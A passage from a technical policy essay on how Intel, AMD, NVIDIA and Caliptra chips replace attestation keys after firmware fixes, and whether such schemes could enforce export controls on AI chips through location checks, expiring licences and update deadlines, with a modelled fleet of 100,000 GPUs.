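The root seed belongs to the secure processor, which is separate from the main cores, so forged microcode alone should not be able to reach the seed. AMD could therefore recover much as Intel does. AMD released microcode that helps prevent attackers from loading malicious updates and, for some platforms, new SEV firmware so that attestation could show the fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD also raised the version numbers, which gives a fixed machine a new VCEK. Operators had to install a new BIOS image and restart before relying parties could see the change. EPYC chips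 older than Milan have no VCEK, so a fix cannot give them a new signing key.

### Keys that depend on the code

Intel and AMD put a version number into the key derivation. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the industry group Trusted Computing Group, uses a measurement of the firmware instead. wolfSSL's *Caliptra* explains that each stage of start-up combines its own secret with a measurement of the next component:

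```
secret for the next stage = F( own secret, hash of the next component )
```

Suppose a chip's ROM has a secret S. Before starting firmware A, the ROM computes F(S, hash of A), blocks access to S and passes the result to A. An attacker then uses a flaw in A to steal that result. When the manufacturer releases a fixed version B, the ROM computes F(S, hash of B) instead, and the stolen value doesn't help the attacker find this new one. If the attacker restarts the chip with A, the ROM only produces A's value again. The chip therefore has a key when running B that it could not compute when running A, as long as the ROM keeps S safe and the hash covers the part of the firmware that changed.

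DICE keys have no order, so B cannot compute A's secret. Anything A sealed becomes unreadable unless A transfers the data before the update, whereas an updated SGX enclave can still open its old files. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* considers DICE as a repair for AMD's design and notes two drawbacks. Updated machines could no longer attest at an earlier version, and AMD could not release several firmware builds with the same version number and key.

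A relying party also cannot tell from two firmware hashes which release is newer, so it needs a list of acceptable hashes from someone who knows. A design can combine the two approaches. For example, OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes an open-source security chip whose key manager supports both software measurements and key versions.

A manufacturer's statement that a chip uses DICE leaves many details unspecified. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* lists "what is in the input, exactly?" among the questions each implementation has to answer. If the manufacturer leaves a component out of the input, fixing that component does not change the key.

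### What an NVIDIA GPU shows the hospital

The H100, from the Hopper generation, was NVIDIA's first GPU with full confidential computing. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how it works. Because the GPU's firmware is closed, they studied the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

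Each GPU has a Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burns into its fuses during manufacture and which never changes. A separate attestation key signs the reports. Suppose the hospital now analyses its scans on a rented H100:

1. A verifier program in the hospital's protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its device identity, and the driver supplies the other three, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
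2. The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records, which cover firmware and settings.
4. The report identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifest for each, a signed list of the measurements that the release should produce.
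5. It compares the measurements in the report with those in the manifests, and any mismatch makes attestation fail.

The status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so an attacker could reuse such a response for at most a day. The verifier can also include a random number in its request to check that the response is new.

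NVIDIA's verifier looks up the manifest for whichever firmware or driver release the GPU reports, whereas Intel's TCB Info ranks releases from newest to oldest. NVIDIA's manifest service has separate entries for each driver and VBIOS release, as another IETF wiki page shows. A GPU with year-old firmware therefore passes if its measurements are correct and NVIDIA has not revoked that release's manifest.

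The hospital can be stricter. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results that the verifier returns, gives the driver and VBIOS versions separately, so the hospital's software can require a minimum for each. As a starting point, NVIDIA's release notes give VBIOS 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum for one confidential mode on the H100.

All of this information comes from NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority can check a GPU's evidence with its own copy of the verifier, but Intel says the service still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need an account and an access key to use these services. A relying party without an account cannot complete the check unless someone else supplies the data.

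### What a firmware fix changes on the GPU

According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and "specific firmware measurements". It then signs a certificate for that key with its Device Identity Key, following the DICE pattern. The GPU can therefore certify its own new key when it starts, whereas an Intel processor needs a certificate from Intel for each patch level.

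Suppose the firmware that enters the derivation has a flaw in version A. Someone steals the attestation key, and NVIDIA releases version B:

- The thief signs a report that contains version B's measurements with the key from version A. The verifier compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the report, finds that they do not match, and rejects the forgery.
- The thief signs a report that admits to version A. Everything matches, and the forgery passes until NVIDIA revokes the manifest for A or the hospital sets a higher minimum.

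Now suppose the flaw is in firmware that is not used to derive the attestation key. The fix changes a measurement in the report, but the key stays the same. If the flaw never exposed the key, the hospital loses nothing by this. If it did, the GPU keeps using a stolen key after the fix, and the thief can sign reports that contain the new measurements.

An outsider cannot tell from the public documents which of these cases applies to a given fix. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU derives the key after loading and authenticating the first piece of updatable firmware on its control processor, but they do not name the measurements that enter the key. NVIDIA's list of verifier results mentions the firmware identifier but does not define what it covers.

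NVIDIA is more open about BlueField-3, its network processor for data centres. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* confirms that it uses DICE. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable code, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. A relying party can use this to work out which updates should produce a new signing key. A similar page for the GPUs would answer most of the open questions about their keys.

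An attacker would need only the Device Identity Key to sign certificates for their own attestation keys and claim to be running any firmware version. New firmware could not fix this, just as it could not fix the extraction of Intel's root key.

### Revoking a GPU and blocking old firmware

NVIDIA distinguishes between bad firmware and bad devices. If NVIDIA has revoked the manifest for a driver or VBIOS, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to switch to an unrevoked version. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the guide recommends no longer using the device or software and obtaining a replacement. These two cases correspond roughly to Intel's OutOfDate and Revoked statuses.

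NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which certificate standards define as a revocation the issuer can later lift. The verifier then adds a warning to its result. A hold could be useful while NVIDIA investigates a suspected theft, since a permanent revocation would leave an honest owner with a GPU that can never attest again.

According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the status service has covered the H100 since 29 July 2023 and the switches that connect GPUs to each other since August 2024. Like Intel's revocation lists, it helps only after the manufacturer has learned of a theft.

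Much less is public about how the GPUs block old firmware. NVIDIA says in a blog post that it added firmware revocation during the Turing and Ampere generations, before the H100. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), lists fuses for "microcode revocation" among the hardware settings that the H100 measures for its attestation report. NVIDIA can therefore presumably blow a fuse to stop a GPU from loading an older release that still has a valid signature.

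The public documents do not explain when NVIDIA uses these fuses, whether an ordinary update blows them, or how many times a GPU can blow fuses before it runs out of them. They also do not describe any link between the fuses and the attestation key. CENSUS, a security company that tested H100s on Google's cloud, found that attestation worked as expected but criticised "opaque firmware trust anchors that cannot be independently verified".

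This gap matters because the operator may install any firmware NVIDIA has signed. The threat model used by Gu and colleagues includes an operator who replaces the VBIOS. If the fuses do not block a vulnerable release, the GPU will run it and report its measurements correctly, and the relying party has to recognize the release as vulnerable and reject it.

### A root of trust for any chip

A company that designs an AI accelerator can use Caliptra instead of developing its own attestation hardware. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a block of hardware and firmware that designers can build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an organisation for open-source hardware, released version 1.0 of the specification in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra creates a DICE identity at start-up that the rest of the chip can use to sign attestation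 reports.

Caliptra also stores a security version number in fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the number can only rise. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* assumes an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for example through its flash memory or a network server, and tries to install an old version with a valid signature. Each signed firmware image contains a version number, and the ROM compares it with the number in the fuses before running the image.

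Suppose the fuses of an accelerator are at version 4:

| Firmware image | What the ROM does |
|---|---|
| Version 3, with a known flaw | Refuses to run it |
| Version 4 | Runs it |
| Version 5, with a new fix | Runs it |
| Version 4, after the chip has raised its fuses to 5 | Refuses to run it |

An Intel processor will still run old microcode but cannot compute the newer keys with it, whereas Caliptra's ROM stops old firmware from running at all. Blocking the firmware protects better against a flaw that damages something other than keys, but it takes effect only once the fuses have changed. An accelerator whose owner never installs version 5 keeps its fuses at 4 and continues to run version 4. Raising the fuse value is also irreversible, so if version 5 is faulty, the owner cannot return to version 4 while waiting for a fix.

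The fuses do not replace a stolen key either. Caliptra relies on DICE for that, and its identity keys change when the measured firmware changes, even between releases with the same version number. CHIPS Alliance's documentation lists the version fuses among the registers that the ROM uses for DICE derivations, along with the chip's secret seed and 256 bits of "field entropy". As the name suggests, this is randomness to be added after the chip leaves the factory, so it could make later keys depend on a secret that the manufacturer never had.

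The number of updates is limited because the current ROM uses 128 bits of fuses for a single firmware version number. If each increase blows one more bit, a chip can raise its firmware version 128 times, which should be enough for security fixes. CHIPS Alliance gave version 1.1 two separate numbers, with 32 bits for the first updatable code and 128 for the code that runs afterwards.

Two accelerators that both contain Caliptra could differ in whether they accept old firmware, because one fuse turns off version checking. A buyer still has to ask how the manufacturer configured the chip. It is unclear which AI accelerators, if any, had shipped with Caliptra by late 2026.

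### How the designs compare

| Design | Signing key after a firmware fix | Rollback protection | Who publishes status | How one device is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX with DCAP | New key for each patch level | Old microcode can run but cannot compute newer keys | Intel, in TCB Info | Intel puts its PCK certificate on a revocation list |
| AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | New key whenever a component's version number rises | Old firmware can run but cannot compute newer keys, except on Milan, where it can expose the root seed | AMD, in security bulletins; the relying party sets the minimum | AMD would have to cancel or withhold the certificates for all of the chip's versions |
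| NVIDIA H100 | Fixed identity key; the attestation key changes with some of the firmware, but NVIDIA has not said which parts | Revocation fuses exist, but NVIDIA has not published how it uses them | NVIDIA, through reference manifests and its online status service | NVIDIA revokes its certificate, and the owner needs a replacement |
| Caliptra | Fixed secret in the fuses; identity keys change with the measured firmware | Version fuses block older firmware, unless the chip's maker has switched the check off | Depends on the chip's maker | Depends on the chip's maker |

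## Would the SGX scheme work for AI chips whose owners resist updating?

Cloud companies attest their GPUs because customers want proof that their data are safe. Governments and researchers have also proposed using attestation to enforce export rules or agreements between states. A chip would prove where it is, which chip it is or what it is computing, but its owner may want the proof to be false.

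### Proving where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview about a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that compared five ways to check a chip's location. Only a visit by an inspector and a method that times signals between the chip and trusted servers met all of CSET's criteria.

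In the timing method, a server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key stored on the chip, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server.

The timing only locates the device that holds the key, which may not be the GPU. Suppose an owner in a permitted country uses a firmware flaw to extract a GPU's signing key, copies the key to a cheap computer and ships the GPU abroad. The computer stays behind and answers every message on time, so the GPU appears not to have moved. Researchers fooled SGX's relying parties in the same way, using ordinary software to sign quotes with a stolen key.

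The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and signal timing. In November 2026 Congress was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation. An industry association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a congressman who supports the bill says that NVIDIA, a member of that association, privately told him it could meet them.

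NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs and covers more than 100,000 of them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites in person. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that NVIDIA did not give a start date or say what happens to companies that decline.

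### What the proposals say about patches and leaked keys

Some proposals would let a chip run only while it has permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops offline licensing, an idea from two earlier studies, one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one for RAND, both US research institutes. A regulator signs licences, and a chip without a current one stops computing. In Petrie's design, each licence names one chip and allows it a number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 GHz.

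In Petrie's proposal, the chip refuses firmware below a stored minimum version, as Caliptra does, so owners who have not raised the minimum past a flawed release can keep running it indefinitely. The manufacturer would fix the flaw, tell owners to install the fix and raise the minimum, and have each chip attest that its owner has done both. Attestation identifies the owners who comply but doesn't force the others to update.

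*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design that would force owners to update. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the chip's signing key. The second processor could require firmware updates at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if the owner missed one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cautions that firmware updates would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, and that firmware protections do not fully resist physical attacks.

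The proposals differ on whether keys will leak. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which supports the Act of that name, describes the chip's private key as unextractable. The SGX record gives little support for such confidence, since Intel also designed its attestation keys never to leave the processor, and attackers still extracted some. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* assumes that someone with physical access might extract the key, and proposes recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small tests, this method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but it would be harder in a real fleet, with thousands of near-identical chips and owners trying to imitate one of them.

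Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard is that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware will resist every attacker. This standard fits the history of SGX better than requiring tamper-proof hardware. Chip designers can assume that some keys will leak and plan for what happens next.

### What changes when the owner is the suspect

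TCB recovery puts pressure on operators to update because relying parties can take their secrets and their business elsewhere. An export regulator has no such secret to withhold. An accelerator trains models as fast with old firmware as with new, and a bad attestation status alone doesn't hurt its owner.

SGX also works best when operators want to pass attestation, as most cloud companies do, so they patch when they can. The smuggler in the example wants to avoid the update, because relying parties would then expect answers signed with a new key. Only the GPU can compute that key, and the GPU is in the wrong country. Honest owners may also put off an update, for instance to avoid interrupting a long training run, and the regulator can't tell remotely whether a late owner is honest or a smuggler.

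A hospital or a blockchain can reject machines that fail attestation if it has enough good ones. A regulator can't simply ignore chips that fail, because those are the ones it most wants to find.

Under an agreement between states, chip owners may also distrust the manufacturer. SGX users accept Intel's microcode because they have already decided to trust Intel, but a government might have to accept repeated firmware updates from a company subject to a rival's laws. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The evidence was weak, since the regulator's statement relied on what unnamed American experts had supposedly revealed. Still, a government that believes the allegations has a reason to refuse updates even if it has smuggled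 nothing.

In other respects, new keys would help more here than they did for SGX. A patch could not make the Secret Network's leaked seed secret again, but once a chip has a sound new key, its next location report is reliable whatever leaked before. Reports from the vulnerable period remain doubtful, though location reports go out of date anyway. A stolen key also does less damage if every chip has its own. One machine was enough to expose the whole Secret Network, but an owner who wants to hide 10,000 GPUs needs 10,000 keys. Attaching an interposer to each GPU would be slow, whereas a program that exploits a firmware flaw can be copied to all of them, and firmware flaws are the kind that TCB recovery can repair.

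SGX's method of making new keys would therefore suit these chips well, but their owners have no reason to install the update.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would give owners that reason to update, because a chip would lose permission to compute when its licence ran out. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence until the chip attested that it had the current firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this kind of renewal, which depends on evidence of compliance.

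In a firmware-based design, the flaw may be in the code that enforces the licence. A chip whose signing key is exposed will still halt when its licence runs out if the cycle counter is intact, but if the flaw lets the owner switch off the counter, the chip can keep running without a valid licence. Owners could also stockpile licences. Petrie would have regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more, but someone with a stolen key could forge that attestation. Enforcing the licence on a separate processor, as in the flexible-guarantee design, would be safer, provided the flaw is not in that processor.

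The most obvious objection is that an outage at the licensing service could stop honest owners' chips. If the service failed for a week and no chip had a spare licence, six-day licences would all expire and every chip in the fleet would stop. With 90-day licences that expire on evenly spread dates, about 8% would stop. Longer licences therefore protect honest owners, but they also give a hostile owner more time before its chips stop. Storing several licences on each chip, as Petrie suggests, has the same drawback.

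A data centre with no network connection could still get licences. Petrie notes that its owner could email the regulator a list of chip identifiers. Licences are small files, so someone could carry them in on a disk, along with the firmware update. This takes work, and the site can't use signal timing to prove where it is.

The hardest objection is that whoever signs the licences can coerce another country by refusing to sign new ones, which would shut down its AI chips. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, in case one regulator's key is stolen. That would also stop one government from issuing licences alone. But any bloc with more than a third of the votes could then halt every chip by refusing to sign.

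The Chip Security Act avoids this conflict. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a ban, but the quoted words only say that the bill does not require such mechanisms. They come from a text older than the March 2026 version.

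### Services a manufacturer can withhold

A manufacturer can pressure owners to update without touching the chips. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment when a company applies to buy more chips. Similarly, cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join NVIDIA's monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

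This threat works on companies that expect to buy again. It has little effect on someone who bought smuggled GPUs from a reseller and never expected a warranty. Tavenner's article explains that chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, so the manufacturer may not know whom to threaten.

Customers can also press owners to update. If an owner rents out GPUs, its clients can refuse to send confidential data to machines with old firmware, just as the hospital can. A model developer could release encrypted model weights only to patched GPUs. Neither measure would put pressure on an owner who trains its own models on its own data.

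Withholding service raises milder objections than licences do, because a wrong decision does not stop any chip. An outage in the attestation service might delay a repair or an order. A disconnected site could lose support for failing to report, although the manufacturer could accept evidence delivered by hand. Withholding service can still be coercive if a government tells the manufacturer whom to cut off. Even without a government, a company with most of the market has a lot of power over its customers.

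### Treating a silent chip as missing

A regulator could also leave the chip running and act if it fails to send a valid report. After a deadline, the regulator would accept only reports signed with keys for the new firmware version. It would list any chip that had not sent one as unaccounted for, ask the owner for an explanation and, if necessary, send an inspector. Signing a report with a key stolen from the old version would then have the same result as sending no report.

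This kind of pressure fits export rules best of those available, because it requires no kill switch and does not depend on the chip to shut itself down. Licences make sense only if the aim is to stop unapproved computing, and only on hardware that can enforce them when the main firmware fails.

Outages would cause false alarms. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could flood the timing servers with traffic or manipulate network delays. CSET estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers. If an attack stopped half the chips from reporting, a few hundred missing chips would be hidden among thousands whose owners were complying. A regulator could guard against this by waiting for several missed reports before acting and by checking whether nearby sites stopped reporting at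 the same time.

A deliberately disconnected site sends no reports over a network. Its owner could deliver signed reports on a disk, which would prove the chips' identity and firmware version but not their location, because nobody would have timed the chips' replies. Such sites would need regular visits.

Under an agreement between states, the side that controls the updates could withhold them from the other side's chips, declare those chips overdue, and use that as a pretext to demand inspections. To prevent this, the time allowed for updating would have to start only when both sides confirmed that the update was available.

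A list of silent chips also helps only if the regulator already knew about the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, so nobody can ask their owners why the chips are silent.

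### What the chips and the rules would need

The differences from SGX lead to these requirements:

1. Every chip has version-bound keys from the first one sold. Otherwise no update can replace a leaked key, as on AMD's first two EPYC generations. R Street reports that CSET recommends signing location reports in firmware, partly because new hardware would not cover chips already in use. That choice gets reports sooner, but it does not give old chips the hardware to replace a stolen key. New hardware takes years. Ansari cites an estimate for one mechanism, on-chip metering of computation, of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to become widespread.

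2. No updatable code can read the root key. A small fixed circuit should take the root key and the firmware version and release only the derived key. AMD's Milan shows the danger of the alternative, because old firmware there can expose the root seed. For an agreement between states, the root key should also include randomness that the manufacturer never sees, or the manufacturer could forge any chip's reports.

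3. Owners get updates directly from the chip's manufacturer, in a form they can install without a network connection. SGX fixes lost weeks or months at the board makers.

4. The rules fix the deadline before anyone finds a flaw. It starts when owners can get a working update, and moves only if the update proves faulty. Intel, by contrast, has lengthened its grace periods over time.

5. The regulator can revoke a single chip without affecting the rest of its model line. An honest owner whose key leaked also needs a way back, such as an inspection followed by a reset like the one on Xeon Scalable servers.

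6. Inspectors can visit. Someone has to look into silent chips and check for interposers. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act speaks of "periodic" audits, which need not be a surprise, so an owner could rearrange the chips before the inspector arrives.

Checking documents is a weaker substitute for inspecting the chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that most of its methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or owner, who could falsify documents, though it argues that the costs of evading several methods add up. Under the much stricter regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, all chips covered by an agreement would be in monitored buildings, and inspectors would have hardware powered off if they could not verify its use. This would require little trust in the chips' keys, but far more access than an export regulator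 normally has.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

An invented fleet shows how much depends on the deadline and the speed of updates. It is about as large as the one NVIDIA's tool covers. The assumptions are:

- All 100,000 chips have a flaw that exposes their signing keys. The manufacturer discloses the flaw and releases the fix on the same day.
- Dishonest owners have moved 2,000 of the chips to a forbidden country. They stole the keys by the day of disclosure, use them to send false reports, and never install the fix. The share, 2%, is close to the ratio of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips to the 20.2 million worldwide.
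- The other 98,000 chips belong to honest owners. The number still unpatched halves after each fixed period, the median update time.
- The regulator accepts reports from the old version until the deadline and rejects them afterwards.
- The fix works, nobody extracts the new keys, and there are no outages.

For a deadline of D days and a median update time of m days, the number of honest chips that miss the deadline is:

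```
locked out = 98,000 × 2^(−D/m)
```

The calculation uses three values for m. Two are the delays that van Schaik and colleagues measured for SGX fixes, 52 days at the typical board maker and 125 at the slowest. These delays don't include installation time, so they may be too short. The third, 10 days, is a guess at how long direct delivery from the manufacturer might take.

| Deadline | Chips wrongly trusted until then | Hidden computing, in chip-years | Honest chips locked out, m = 10 | m = 52 | m = 125 |
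|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,000 | 160 | 12,300 | 65,700 | 83,000 |
| 90 days | 2,000 | 490 | 190 | 29,500 | 59,500 |
| 12 months | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 760 | 12,900 |

A chip-year is one chip running for a year. The number of wrongly trusted chips is the same in each row because the thefts came first, and it falls to zero at the deadline. A longer deadline gives the hidden chips more time to compute.

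No deadline looks good if updates take as long as they typically did for SGX. If chips that miss the deadline lose their licence, a 30-day deadline stops two thirds of the honest chips, and a 90-day deadline stops almost a third. A twelve-month deadline stops very few honest chips but takes a full year to catch the hidden ones. Delivering updates faster helps more than changing the deadline. With a median delay of 10 days, a 90-day deadline catches the hidden chips and stops about 190 honest ones. The three-month update rule in the flexible-guarantee proposal is therefore reasonable only if updates arrive much faster than they did for SGX.

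The speed of updates matters just as much if missing the deadline only puts a chip on a list for inspection. With a 90-day deadline and a median update time of 52 days, the list has about 31,500 chips, of which 6% are missing. With a median of 10 days, it has about 2,190, of which 91% are missing. Isolated sites would add to the list. If 1,000 of the chips that aren't missing were at sites that install updates every six months, about half of those would miss a 90-day deadline through no fault of their owners.

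The example involves only one security flaw, but SGX had many. Suppose a new flaw that exposes keys becomes public every six months. With a 12-month deadline, a dishonest owner can keep sending false reports indefinitely. Before the first deadline, the owner installs the first fix on the hidden GPU and uses the second flaw to steal the new key. With a 90-day deadline, the first stolen key expires about three months before the second flaw appears, and during that time the GPU has to report its real location or stop reporting. The deadline therefore has to be shorter than the usual time between such flaws. Intel's last four recoveries began three to six months apart, although not all of them involved stolen keys.

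An owner can bridge that gap by finding a flaw before the manufacturer does, or by reading keys from the hardware with an interposer or similar device. In that second case, all 2,000 chips stay trusted after every deadline until an inspector visits the address and finds the cheap computer.
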